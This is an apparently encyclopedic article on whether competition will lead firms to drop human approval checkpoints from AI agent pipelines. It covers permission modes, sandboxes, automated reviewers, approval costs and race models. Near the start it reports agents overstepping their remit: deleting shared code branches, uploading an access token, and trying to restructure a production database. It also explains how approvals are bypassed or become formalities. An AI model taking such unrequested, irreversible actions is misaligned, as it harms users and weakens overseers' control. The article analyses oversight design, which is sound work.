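# Competitive pressure to remove human approval from AI agent pipelines

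## Human approval in agent pipelines

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as opening files, running commands, querying databases or sending messages, and carries them out through software tools. An agent pipeline is a chain of these actions, with or without people between them. When people are involved, they usually work through an approval checkpoint, where the agent must stop until a person says yes or no. The time between the agent's request and the answer is the approval latency. Depending on its settings, the same agent may meet a checkpoint every minute or work for hours without one. Whether commercial competition will lead firms to remove these checkpoints is disputed.

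Approval stops exist because agents sometimes do things that nobody asked for. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps a log of such incidents in its own work. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and one that tried to restructure a live production database. Anthropic attributes these to overeagerness, meaning that the model took more initiative than the user intended. A bad edit to a text file takes seconds to reverse, but only a check beforehand can prevent the damage from an irreversible action, such as sending a payment or publishing a secret, whose effects nobody can reasonably undo.

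### One task, step by step

Coding agents are the clearest example of human approval, because their makers publish which actions trigger a request for it. Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to fix a bug that charges some customers twice for delivery. The agent first reads the project's files, which changes nothing, and then edits the faulty one. The edit is easy to undo because developers keep code under version control, which stores earlier versions of the files.

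Next the agent runs the project's tests by giving the operating system a command. Commands are harder to judge than edits because one short line can start a script that does almost anything. The tests need a missing library, so the agent has to fetch it over the network. With network access, private data can leave the machine, and hostile instructions hidden in a web page can come in. When the tests pass, the agent pushes its work (uploads it to the team's shared repository) and opens a pull request, which submits the proposed change for review before it is merged. Deployment follows the merge, and the new code starts to handle real customers' orders.

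The table shows who gives permission at each step in two widely used products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, before users or firms add their own rules. It is based on Anthropic's description of its permission modes and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. An automated reviewer is a separate AI model that allows or blocks an agent's proposed action in place of a person.

| Step | Claude Code, Manual mode | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex, default mode |
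|---|---|---|---|
| Read a project file | nobody | nobody | nobody |
| Edit a project file | the user | nobody | nobody |
| Run the tests | the user | automated reviewer | nobody |
| Download a library | the user | automated reviewer | the user |
| Push the work, open a pull request | the user | automated reviewer, which normally allows it | the user |
| Merge the pull request | the user | automated reviewer, which blocks it if no person has approved the pull request | the user |
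| Deploy to production | the user | automated reviewer, which blocks it unless the user has specifically authorised it | the user |

Auto mode blocks the agent from merging an unreviewed pull request, but it lets the agent push straight to the repository's main branch, which Anthropic's earlier rules blocked. Whether a person sees the change first then depends on the repository's branch protection rules, which can refuse such a push. Some of the most important checkpoints in a pipeline are therefore outside the agent, in the systems it acts on.

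### The sandbox

Codex users answer no requests in the first three rows because the agent works in a sandbox, a restricted environment in which its actions need no permission. The operating system enforces the limits, which also apply to any program the agent starts. OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes the sandbox, which determines what the agent can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must stop and ask to go further. OpenAI offers three common settings for each. The sandbox may allow the agent only to read, to write within its workspace (roughly the project folder), or to do anything. Under the approval policy, the agent may have to ask before running any command outside a trusted set, only at the sandbox boundary, or never.

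An agent's approval policy and its level of access can be set independently, so the number of approval requests alone is a poor measure of risk. An agent that never asks for approval cannot delete a database if it can only read files, but if it has full access, nothing in its local environment would prevent the deletion.

A sandbox removes most of the approval requests a person would otherwise face. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative example of Codex use inside OpenAI, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the sandbox and 720 needed to cross its boundary. Under manual approval, each of those 720 would have interrupted somebody. The ratio varies with the kind of work and with how much the firm lets the agent do inside the sandbox.

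A sandbox does not check the work done inside it. The agent can still write a faulty payment routine, and in Claude Code a sandboxed command can still delete the project folder. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. This raises the question of who should approve or refuse an agent's requests to act outside the sandbox.

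### Four arrangements

At an approval checkpoint, the agent waits for a person to decide whether it may act. OpenAI (2026) reports that its staff using Codex can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. Checkpoints can also expire. When an agent in Claude Code's auto mode tries to delete something as basic as the user's home directory, a terminal user has two minutes to respond before the software refuses the command and the agent carries on with other work. When a script starts Claude Code with nobody at the screen, the software by default denies any action that needs approval.

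With an automated reviewer, the request goes to a second model instead of a person. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this changes only the reviewer, not the size of the sandbox or which actions need approval. People still serve as a fallback; Claude Code, for example, goes back to asking the user, if a user is available, after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

In asynchronous review, a person examines the work while the agent continues or after it has finished. Claude Code has a mode in which the agent edits project files without asking and the developer reads a line-by-line comparison of the old and new versions afterwards. Review can also start from logs. When security software at OpenAI flags something odd that Codex has done, an AI triage agent examines the records of the original request, the approvals and the results, then passes its analysis to the security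 team. None of this delays the agent, but the reviewer may find a harmful action only after it has taken effect.

In the remaining arrangement, no review, actions run without a person or a model examining them. In Claude Code this mode is called "bypass permissions"; in Codex, a single flag, nicknamed "yolo", turns off both the sandbox and the approvals. Anthropic tells users to run the mode only in isolated environments, and OpenAI recommends reserving full access for controlled containers. Even in this mode, Claude Code still shows a prompt before the most destructive deletions, though users can turn that off too. Agents that run without review can still be limited. Claude Code also has a mode for automated build systems that, instead of waiting for approval, refuses every action that would normally require a prompt unless somebody has approved it in advance.

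Most pipelines mix these arrangements. At the online shop, the individual edits might go unreviewed, an automated reviewer might approve the download, a colleague might read the pull request the next morning, and the deployment might wait for a named engineer to approve it.

### Approving an action, a plan or a finished product

Human approval can also cover different things. Approval of an action covers one command or edit. The person sees exactly what will run but often has little information about why, and a long task can produce dozens of these requests.

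Users can approve an agent's plan before the work begins. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies the project and writes a proposal, and in normal use it cannot edit the code until the user accepts. The user then chooses whether to approve each later edit by hand or let the agent proceed in auto mode. One approval can therefore replace many, but it covers what the agent intends to do and not every command it runs to do it.

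A human approves an agent's product at the end, typically by reviewing a pull request. OpenAI advises developers to treat the agent's code like anyone else's by testing it, reading the changes and recording the decision. Some firms have organised their work around this final review. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight and its engineers review the finished pull requests in the morning, while a team at Adobe does much the same for pricing and promotional pages. But a pull request contains only the proposed change, so it won't show the reviewer if, for example, the agent copied a password to the wrong server along the way.

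Reviewing a pull request is an asynchronous check on everything the agent did while writing the code. It is also an approval checkpoint for the merge if the repository's rules block merging until someone approves. When a firm reports that it has dropped approvals but kept "human review", that review may still be required before a merge, or people may only be in the habit of looking at the code.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes and 3% of its requests to approve a single action. The company takes the low figure as a sign that many people click without reading. This would be approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many approval requests. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because most single commands are harmless and should be approved, whereas a plan has many parts, any of which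 the user might want changed. Anthropic also published the numbers while arguing for moving users away from single-action prompts.

### Who decides

An agent's maker chooses its default settings. Anthropic now starts interactive Claude Code sessions in auto mode by default in the terminal and the VS Code editor, except for organisations on its HIPAA configuration (named after the American health-privacy law), whose sessions start in Manual mode. OpenAI sends approval requests to the user by default. In *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, OpenAI recommends "Ask for approval" for most tasks. Desktop users must enable the two looser modes, "Approve for me" and "Full access", before either appears in the menu.

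The firm that deploys the agent can replace these defaults with a policy. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which employees cannot override, from managed defaults, which they can change during a session. An administrator can require a prompt before every push to a repository, or forbid the setting under which Codex never asks for approval. A firm can also use these controls to reduce human approval by making the automated reviewer compulsory, so that employees can no longer answer those requests themselves. Anthropic gives administrators comparable controls, including the ability to disable auto mode or bypass mode for everyone. However, if Codex cannot fetch a company's cloud-managed requirements and has no valid copy, it runs without them.

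The individual user can often loosen what the other two have set. In Claude Code, a keyboard shortcut changes the mode, and the approval prompt for a command can include an option to approve it and switch to auto mode. Users also write standing rules that let certain commands run without approval. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command beginning with "python", which can run a script that does nearly anything. Some users go further. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode.

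Competitive pressure can act at each of these levels. Makers compete for customers who dislike interruptions, firms compete on output, and an employee with a deadline may just want the task finished. Human approval can also be reduced at one level without a decision at another. A firm may lose most of it without management ever deciding to give it up, because staff received a new default or wrote broad exceptions.

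### The question in dispute

People disagree about where this pressure leads as agents make fewer mistakes and each wait means more lost output. One view is that competition will force firms to drop approvals, because those that still wait will fall behind those that have stopped. Another, which Trębacz and colleagues apply to requests at the sandbox boundary, is that automated reviewers should replace human approvers because they can check actions without holding up the work. A third is that firms will keep the approvals that prevent larger losses than the wait causes.

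## What waiting for approval costs

The competitive pressure to remove approvals depends on how much each wait costs the firm. Suppose the online shop's agent has finished its fix and asks for permission to deploy it. Until somebody answers, the agent is idle and customers go without the fix. The approver also has to read the request and decide, probably after breaking off other work. The checkpoint's cost to the firm is the sum of all these losses.

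Competition changes only how much a company gains by finishing earlier. An idle agent or an interrupted engineer costs the same with or without competitors. Delay does some harm even without competitors, because more customers are charged twice with each hour that passes before the shop deploys its fix. But if another shop is about to launch the same feature, delay can also lose sales, and that risk grows when the other shop stops waiting for approvals.

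### Idle agents

Computing time for an idle agent is cheap. *Held While Waiting* (Sreenivasa, 2026) measured agents on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a cloud hosting service that doesn't charge for processor time while an agent waits, and calculates that computing costs a few per cent as much as the language model. But AgentCore reserves a separate virtual machine for each conversation and counts it against the customer's quota even when it is idle. The waits in this study were for replies from the model, with a median of 2.7 seconds, but an agent that stops for a person should tie up the same resources. A firm with thousands of stopped agents could therefore reach its quota with its processors almost unused.

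Long pauses also make the model's next step more expensive. At every step the model reads the whole conversation so far. Providers cache a processed copy, which can be reused at about a tenth of the normal price, but they discard it after a while. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues logged their own day-to-day use of Claude Code and Codex, mostly at the University of Washington. Reuse started to fail after gaps of more than five minutes and almost always failed after an hour. The median Claude step in their data reused about 126,000 tokens (word fragments). At the list prices they give for Anthropic's Opus models, that much text costs about 6 cents to read from the cache and 79 cents to process and store again.

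*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop in cache use across 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions. The cache supplied an average of 90% of the input while the agent was working, but 55% when the agent resumed after the user's next message. Even so, Zhu and colleagues estimate that caches that lapsed during human pauses accounted for at most 12.8% of their total model costs.

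### Attention and interruptions

The approver's time usually costs more than the agent's. At an assumed $48 an hour, five minutes on a request costs $4, about five times as much as the lapsed cache.

Recovering from the interruption may take a developer longer than making the decision. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research by Meyer and colleagues in which developers who were interrupted on screen needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover when fixing bugs, and 30 to 60 minutes in architecture and security work. This recovery time doesn't apply to every approval. A developer who is already watching the agent isn't pulled away from other work, and someone who answers ten requests in a row only has to recover once.

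Watching an agent also has drawbacks. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular agent users at a large technology company for *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*. Ten often watched the agent to catch its mistakes, but frequently felt they were wasting time. Eleven had switched to other work, which tended to absorb them for longer than they intended. One said that a run might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". These people were mainly waiting for agents to finish, but anyone whose agent may ask for permission at any moment has the same problem, so a checkpoint can take up attention even in a run that never reaches it.

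Better design can reduce some of this disruption. Pu and colleagues gave 16 participants a side panel where they could discuss the task while the agent worked. Participants switched away from the task less and felt less distracted, but reported a higher mental workload. Firms can also hold requests until the approver reaches a natural break, which reduces interruptions but leaves the agents idle for longer.

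### The value of finishing earlier

A delay of a few minutes hardly matters for many agents. According to *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 66% of surveyed production agents can take minutes or longer to respond, and 17% have no explicit time limit. Only 5 of 20 cases studied through interviews needed real-time responses. Most of the others ran in the background, such as preparing insurance approval requests for clinicians, and practitioners said their agents were still ten times faster than people. These figures cover response times, not approvals, but a five-minute approval would leave most of that advantage intact.

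The length of the task also matters. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) describes agents that complete a particle-physics analysis in roughly ten hours, with a human checkpoint before "unblinding", when the analysis first uses the data that decide its result. The checkpoint adds less than 1% to the run time if the physicist answers in five minutes, but it could more than double the run time if the agent reaches it just after the physicist has gone home.

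### Ten thousand actions

An agent that stops often can lose a lot of time even if each answer is quick. In the OpenAI example from April 2026, agents would have had to wait for a person on 720 of 10,000 actions under manual approval. Trębacz and colleagues report that they had to wait on only 3 under OpenAI's automated reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests and refused 7, and after 4 of those refusals the agent found a safer way to continue. Assuming a person takes five minutes to answer each request, the agents would wait a total of 60 hours under manual approval and 15 minutes under automated review.

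For comparison, the agents that Zhu and colleagues logged took 2,783 hours to answer requests involving about 430,000 tool calls, or about 23 seconds per call. At that pace, 10,000 actions take about 64 hours, so 60 hours of waiting would nearly double the time. This comparison is rough because the two groups did different work and may not have counted actions in the same way.

If people answer in one minute, the waits shrink to 12 hours without the automated reviewer and 3 minutes with it. The number of requests also varies by setting. A firm that lets its sandbox download common libraries would see fewer than 720, while one whose agents mostly send messages to customers might see far more. The 15 minutes also exclude the automated reviewer's own time. At an assumed five seconds per request, its 720 decisions would add an hour.

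*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), which deals with agents in finance, expresses the relationship as a formula. Simplified, it is:

average time per case = automated processing time + (share of cases sent to a person × time for human review)

At the OpenAI ratios, if a person takes five minutes to answer, human review adds an average of 21.6 seconds to each action under manual approval and less than a tenth of a second under automated review. Sending fewer cases to a person can therefore save much more time than making the agent faster.

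### Measured waits

Few independent measurements of approval latency exist. Zhu and colleagues come closest, with a study of about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers between September 2025 and June 2026. Waiting for a person made up 92.3% of session time, or 64.3% when each gap is capped at an hour. Most of this was time people spent reading the results, thinking about what to ask next, or leaving a session open overnight, which has nothing to do with approvals. In a larger set of the data on the project's website, SyFI TraceLab, the median wait for a person's next message was about 86 seconds, but waits of more than an hour accounted for about 90% of the idle time.

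The Codex logs offer better evidence of approval latency. They record how long each tool call took in total and how long the command itself ran. The difference includes any wait for approval, along with start-up time and other overhead. SyFI TraceLab reports a difference of 129.7 out of 598.6 hours, or about 22%, and treats this as an upper bound on approval waits. The difference averages 1.4 seconds per call, compared with 21.6 seconds in the OpenAI illustration. If 7.2% of these calls had stopped for a person, as in that illustration, the average wait for an answer would have been at most about 19 seconds.

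These developers evidently had few approval requests or answered them very quickly. The published data don't record approvals as separate events, so we can't tell which. The measurement therefore puts an upper limit on the time these developers lost waiting for approvals. But they chose their own settings, and a firm that required approvals its staff had switched off could lose much more time.

### When requests queue

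So far the approver has been free to answer each request as it arrives. If several agents share an approver, requests have to queue. The standard formula for a queue with a single server is:

mean time from request to answer = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity is the number of requests the approver can handle per hour, and arrivals are the number that come in per hour. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random, that some decisions take much longer than others, and that the approver handles requests in the order they arrive. The table shows the result for an approver who can handle an average of 10 requests an hour. The last column shows the result with a second approver taking requests from the same queue.

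| Requests per hour | Mean time, one approver | Mean time, two approvers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 9 | 1 hour | 8 minutes |
| 9.5 | 2 hours | 8 minutes |
| 12 | no limit, the queue keeps growing | 9 minutes |

An approver who is busy 95% of the time has almost no spare time to clear a backlog when several requests arrive together. Going from 9 to 9.5 requests an hour therefore doubles the wait, although the workload rises by only 6%. A firm that keeps adding agents may notice little at first and then find that approvals take hours. A second approver solves the problem, but the firm pays another salary and each approver is then idle about half the time.

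The formula doesn't work for a developer with a single agent, because an agent waiting for approval sends no more requests. But if 7.2% of actions need approval and each action takes 23 seconds, an agent would send about 11 requests per hour of working time, and three such agents would keep the approver in the table busy almost constantly.

An approver with a long queue can also speed up by reading less, so very short waits may mean that approvers are checking little. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists approval latency, together with how often approvers edit or reject proposals, as evidence of whether human approval works. If approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the firm's policy allows.

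### When a checkpoint pays for itself

Whether a checkpoint is worth its cost depends on the harm it prevents. On average, it pays when:

chance that the action is harmful × catch rate × loss > cost of the checkpoint

The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that the approver stops. The loss is what a harmful action would cost the firm if it went ahead, after allowing for backups and anything else that would limit the damage. The cost includes all four components and, strictly speaking, the cost of false blocks, which are harmless actions that the approver stops.

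Suppose, for illustration, that each approval costs $4 and that 1 action in 10,000 is harmful. If the approver catches 90% of harmful actions, the checkpoint saves money when the loss from a harmful action exceeds about $44,000, which is $4 divided by (0.0001 × 0.9). In an Anthropic experiment, paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, the loss must exceed about $294,000. An inattentive approver costs about as much as a careful one but is worth having only when the potential loss is much larger.

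More reliable agents raise these thresholds. If only 1 action in 100,000 is harmful, the loss must exceed $444,000 at the higher catch rate and $2.9 million at the lower one. Harmful actions are then a tenth as common, but the approver takes just as long to read each request and the agent still waits for the answer. As agents improve, even a firm with no competitors has more reason to drop checkpoints. Competition adds to this by making it more valuable to finish earlier. If a rival's speed raises the cost of each wait from $4 to $8, every threshold doubles.

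Firms can lower the loss at which approval pays for itself by asking for approval only where harm is likely. Suppose the one harmful action in 10,000 is always among the 720 that need to leave the sandbox. The chance of harm per approval is then 1 in 720. If reviewers catch 90% of harmful actions, approval pays for itself when a harmful action would cost the firm more than $3,200. If they catch 13.6%, the threshold is about $21,000. An average for the whole pipeline can make approvals look wasteful when the problem is that the firm asks for them in the wrong places.

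### From saved time to delivered work

The largest published estimate of what firms gain by removing these waits comes from Anthropic, which sells auto mode, an alternative to waiting for approval. In August 2026 it reported that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. It attributes the gain to agents working longer without interruption, but it doesn't explain how it made the comparison or whether it adjusted for differences between the groups.

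The people who adopt auto mode may well differ from those who don't. They may already have used agents more heavily, or work on projects with good automated tests, where it is safer to let an agent work unsupervised. They may also have moved to a newer model around the same time. Any of these could increase the number of pull requests without a change in approvals.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had a related problem in its study of developer productivity. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. Anthropic's comparison is more likely to overstate the benefit, since people who expect to gain from auto mode have the most reason to turn it on. METR also found its time measurements unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. Running several agents also makes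 it harder to estimate how much waiting for approval slows developers down, because a stopped agent matters less to someone who has three others working.

More pull requests do not necessarily mean more finished software either. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main platform for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, to reduce the number of unrecorded AI users in the comparison group. Among developers who had adopted every kind of tool up to autonomous agents, commits (saved sets of code changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and software releases by only 30%.

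For agents that work alongside a developer, pull requests rose by 65% but releases rose by 20%. At the same ratio, Anthropic's 25% increase would mean about 8% more releases. This extrapolation is loose, but it suggests how much a count of pull requests could overstate the commercial gain from removing approvals.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to work that people still do, such as reviewing pull requests and managing releases. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before it with further effort. If AI multiplies the earlier output by A while that effort stays the same, the stage's own output rises by a factor of:

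[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly the stage depends on the earlier output, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily that output can replace the further effort. They estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3 and extra code is a poor substitute for human work. If θ is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26%.

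If this account is right, a firm gains little by removing approval prompts while the agent writes code if the finished code then waits for a reviewer. The pressure to remove human approval should be stronger later in the pipeline, where pull requests pile up. However, the study measures the adoption of AI tools, not the removal of approvals, and it leaves out most software that firms build for their own use. The model also assumes that AI output is worthless until a person reviews it, except in the extreme case where it needs no review, so it cannot show what a firm would gain by releasing code before a review it still needs.

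## The case that rivals will force approvals out

Suppose another online shop starts deploying its agents' code without waiting for a person to approve it, and nothing goes wrong for several months. People who expect approvals to disappear think the first shop will then drop them too, even if its managers would rather keep them.

### The argument

The argument starts with the delay that human approval adds to every request. As agents make fewer mistakes, fewer approvals catch enough of them to justify the delay, so even a firm without rivals would gradually drop approvals, starting with the least useful.

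Competition could push the firm to remove more approvals. If customers go to whoever delivers first, a firm that waits for approvals loses sales as well as time. It loses those sales even if the approvals prevent more harm than the delay causes, so it may have to give up approvals it would have kept without a rival.

Firms also don't pay for all the harm their agents do. If an unreviewed deployment leaks customers' addresses, the customers suffer much of the damage. A firm that compares only its own losses with the cost of waiting for approval will remove some approvals that would be worth keeping if it counted everyone's losses.

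Even careful managers could make this choice, because a firm can fully understand the danger and still conclude that it would lose more by being the only one to wait.

### A game with two shops

The table shows the argument as a game in which two shops each decide whether to keep human approval of deployments. The numbers are annual profits in arbitrary units, with the first shop's profit listed first.

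| | Second shop keeps approvals | Second shop removes them |
|---|---|---|
| First shop keeps approvals | 10, 10 | 6, 13 |
| First shop removes them | 13, 6 | 8, 8 |

If the second shop keeps its approvals, the first earns 13 by removing its own and 10 by keeping them. If the second shop removes them, the first earns 8 by removing its own and 6 by keeping them. The first shop does better by removing its approvals either way, and the same is true of the second. Both therefore remove them and earn 8 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had kept them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact size, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out about a similar table for advanced AI development.

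Several kinds of market could produce these payoffs. In one, removing approvals costs a shop a net 2 a year, because the extra errors cost more than the waits did. A shop that is faster than its rival gains 5 in sales, 4 from the rival and 1 from new customers. If only one shop removes approvals, it earns 10 − 2 + 5 = 13 and its rival earns 10 − 4 = 6. If both remove them, neither is faster, so each earns 10 − 2 = 8.

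The dilemma arises in this market only if customers care enough about speed to outweigh the errors. If being faster took only 1 from the rival instead of 5, a shop that removed approvals alone would earn 9, less than it would earn by keeping them. Its rival would also earn 9 by keeping approvals and only 8 by removing them, so both shops would keep their approvals.

The dilemma also depends on speed mainly moving sales from one shop to the other. If faster deployment let each shop sell 3 more even when both were fast, each would earn 11 without approvals and have no reason to regret removing them. Only outsiders might be worse off, and the table doesn't include their losses. The shops could solve the original dilemma with an agreement, but neither would want one in this version.

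The game also assumes a single decision. If the shops compete year after year, each could keep its approvals for as long as the other does. A shop that dropped them first would gain 3 in the first year and lose 2 in every later year. Keeping approvals pays if the shop values profit a year away at 60% or more of the same profit today, which most established firms would. However, each shop must be able to tell whether the other still has approvals, but outsiders can rarely see a company's internal settings. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related result by Fudenberg and Koh, who modelled two firms racing under a common risk of disaster and found that hidden capabilities make it harder for them to sustain a slower pace.

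### The business argument for speed

Business writers mostly defend the premise that slow firms lose business. In *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*, an excerpt from his 2026 book, Cheek argues that firms are most likely to fall behind if they keep a person in the loop for decisions a machine could already have made. His examples are price changes, supply-chain routing and customer support, where the market may have moved by the time managers agree. He says a digital product can now lose its main selling point within hours of launch if a large technology company releases something similar.

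Cheek compares human delay to the reaction time of a driver whose car brakes automatically before he notices the danger. But a driver has a fraction of a second and a shop changing its prices usually has hours, so the comparison doesn't show that a five-minute approval would lose many sales. Cheek would still keep people for decisions where delegation could do real damage, and he expects agents to slow a firm down at first, while staff check their work.

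In *The agentic enterprise*, written for the consultancy Board of Innovation, Chen argues for keeping a checkpoint only if human review changes the outcome. Chen believes that in many workflows it doesn't, and that firms gain a competitive advantage by admitting this. The consultancy Deloitte predicted that in 2026 the most advanced businesses would begin preparing to have people supervise agents rather than approve their steps. These are judgements and forecasts by people who advise companies on AI. Testing them would require comparing the sales of firms that dropped approvals with those of similar firms that kept them.

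The most detailed account of a team working this way comes from OpenAI, which sells the agent involved. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal product for which Codex wrote all the code. Three engineers, later seven, merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months, and Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth as long as it would have by hand. People may review the pull requests but don't have to, and the agents often merge their own. Lopopolo writes that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive" when agents produce far more than people can examine.

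Lopopolo adds that the same practice would be irresponsible in a team with low output, and he doesn't expect the agents' independence to carry over to other projects without similar investment in tools and tests. The team spent every Friday cleaning up poor code until it automated much of that work. The product had hundreds of users inside OpenAI and some outside testers, so an error did less harm than it would in a shop's payment system. The speed also came partly from having agents write the code, and the account doesn't separate that gain from the time saved by skipping human review. At 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, half-hour reviews would have taken each engineer less than two hours a day.

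### When checking costs more than doing

An economic model offers another reason to expect unreviewed work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare what it costs an agent to do a task with what it costs a person to verify the result. In the core version of their model, these costs are:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task / automation capacity

cost to verify = wage × feedback time / human experience

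Tasks range in difficulty from 0 to 1. Automation capacity combines computing power with accumulated knowledge. Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether the result is good, which is milliseconds for some programming errors and years for a business investment. Experience lets an expert judge the result sooner.

A firm uses an agent if the agent costs less than the wage, and it can afford to verify the agent's work if checking costs less than its verification budget. These two conditions divide work into four zones. The examples here come from the online shop.

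| | Verification is affordable | Verification costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is cheaper than a person | Safe Industrial Zone: correcting a delivery charge that tests can confirm | Runaway Risk Zone: rewriting a payment system whose faults may stay hidden for months |
| Person is cheaper than an agent | Human Artisan Zone: photographing an unusual product | Pure Tacit Zone: deciding which country to expand into |

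The share of tasks in the top row grows with automation capacity. If agents are cheaper for 30% of tasks, doubling capacity raises that share to 60%, and doubling it again covers every task. The left-hand column can't expand in the same way, because people take years to gain experience. It can also shrink, since a 20% fall in experience raises the cost of verifying each task by 25%.

Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. The gap can understate the risk. For example, if agents can do 50% of tasks cheaply and people can afford to verify 60%, the gap is −10 percentage points. But if only 30% of tasks are in both groups, another 20% are in the Runaway Risk Zone, where agents can do the tasks cheaply but people can't afford to verify them.

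Catalini and colleagues prove some of their results and assume others. They derive that agents eventually become cheaper than people at every task as automation capacity grows, and that any loss of human experience reduces the share of work people can afford to verify. They also show that bigger verification budgets, more practice for people and faster feedback expand what people can check. But they take wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing as given. They assume that people do less routine work as agents do more, and so get less of the practice that creates experts. They also assume that agents drift away from human intentions when the gap is positive, and derive where this drift settles if human oversight and the gap stay constant.

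The claim most relevant to approvals, that firms will find it profitable to deploy unverified work, comes in an extension that the authors sketch and promise to treat fully later. A firm chooses its verification budget to minimise:

cost of verification + share of harm the firm pays for × expected harm from unverified work

Suppose verification would cost a firm $30,000 and prevent $100,000 of expected harm. If the firm pays for all the harm, it verifies the work. If it pays for only 20%, skipping verification saves it $30,000 and adds $20,000 in expected losses, for a net gain of $10,000, while others lose $80,000. More reliable agents reduce the expected harm, so the firm spends even less on verification. Using more agents gives it reason to spend more, because it has more to lose from unchecked work.

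This calculation includes no rivals, so a monopoly that paid for 20% of the harm would skip verification too. The model supports the premise about harm to outsiders but gives no evidence that rivals' speed forces a firm to follow them. The authors do add that one firm's checking produces tools and lessons that benefit others, which gives every firm a reason to check too little.

Catalini and colleagues model a race between national economies and, more briefly, between the labs that develop AI, but not between firms that use agents. In their formula, each side's payoff is its own capability minus a multiple of its opponent's. They call the contest between economies a prisoner's dilemma, but the formula gives no value to safety, so each side would sacrifice safety for capability even if it didn't care about its opponent. If the multiple is below 1, both sides also get higher payoffs when both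 speed up. There is a dilemma only if safety matters in some way the formula leaves out.

Verification in this sense also requires more than approval. An engineer can approve the new payment system in five minutes, but its faults may take months to appear. A firm in the Runaway Risk Zone might therefore still require approval even though most of the verification no longer happens.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that something like this already happens to people who supervise agents. They review research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also expect long use of automation to erode the skills supervisors need. If they are right, approvers will catch fewer errors over time, and a firm will lose less by removing them.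 Some of the evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, so it is uncertain how quickly people who approve agents' actions will get worse at catching errors.

### Racing when the winner bears the harm

In the verification model, firms take risks because most of the damage falls on others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older model in which competitors may also take risks that threaten themselves. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster.

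A successful winner receives 1, and a disaster leaves everybody with 0. If another team succeeds, each loser receives 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses:

safety = µ / (e × number of teams), up to a maximum of 1

This is the point at which a further small cut in safety no longer benefits a team. The cut raises the team's chance of winning, which is worth more if the team hates losing, but it also raises the chance of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway.

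With two teams, maximum enmity and µ equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If enmity between the two teams falls to 0.5, both choose full safety. Knowing more about capabilities can increase the risk. In the first example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% whether each team learns only its own capability or everybody's.

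*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if a catastrophe would hurt every competitor equally, whoever caused it, its size doesn't affect when each one decides to move. Most harm from agents at an online shop isn't shared equally, because a shop that keeps its approvals avoids the losses from its own bad deployments whatever its rival does.

A race for one decisive prize also differs from ordinary competition because two shops can both stay in business, and the slower one can catch up next month. The formula partly allows for this, because full safety is the best choice when µ is at least e times the number of teams. In such a race, skill matters so much more than corner-cutting that a team gains little by being less safe. For firms deciding about approvals, a lot therefore depends on how much of their success comes from not waiting.

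### Does a delay lose the sale?

Previous studies suggest that short waits often lose few sales. Most of the production agents in the survey described earlier could take minutes or longer to respond, and developers who wrote far more code with AI released only somewhat more software. Customers won't change shops over a five-minute delay they never notice, but an overnight delay in fixing a checkout failure could drive customers to a rival.

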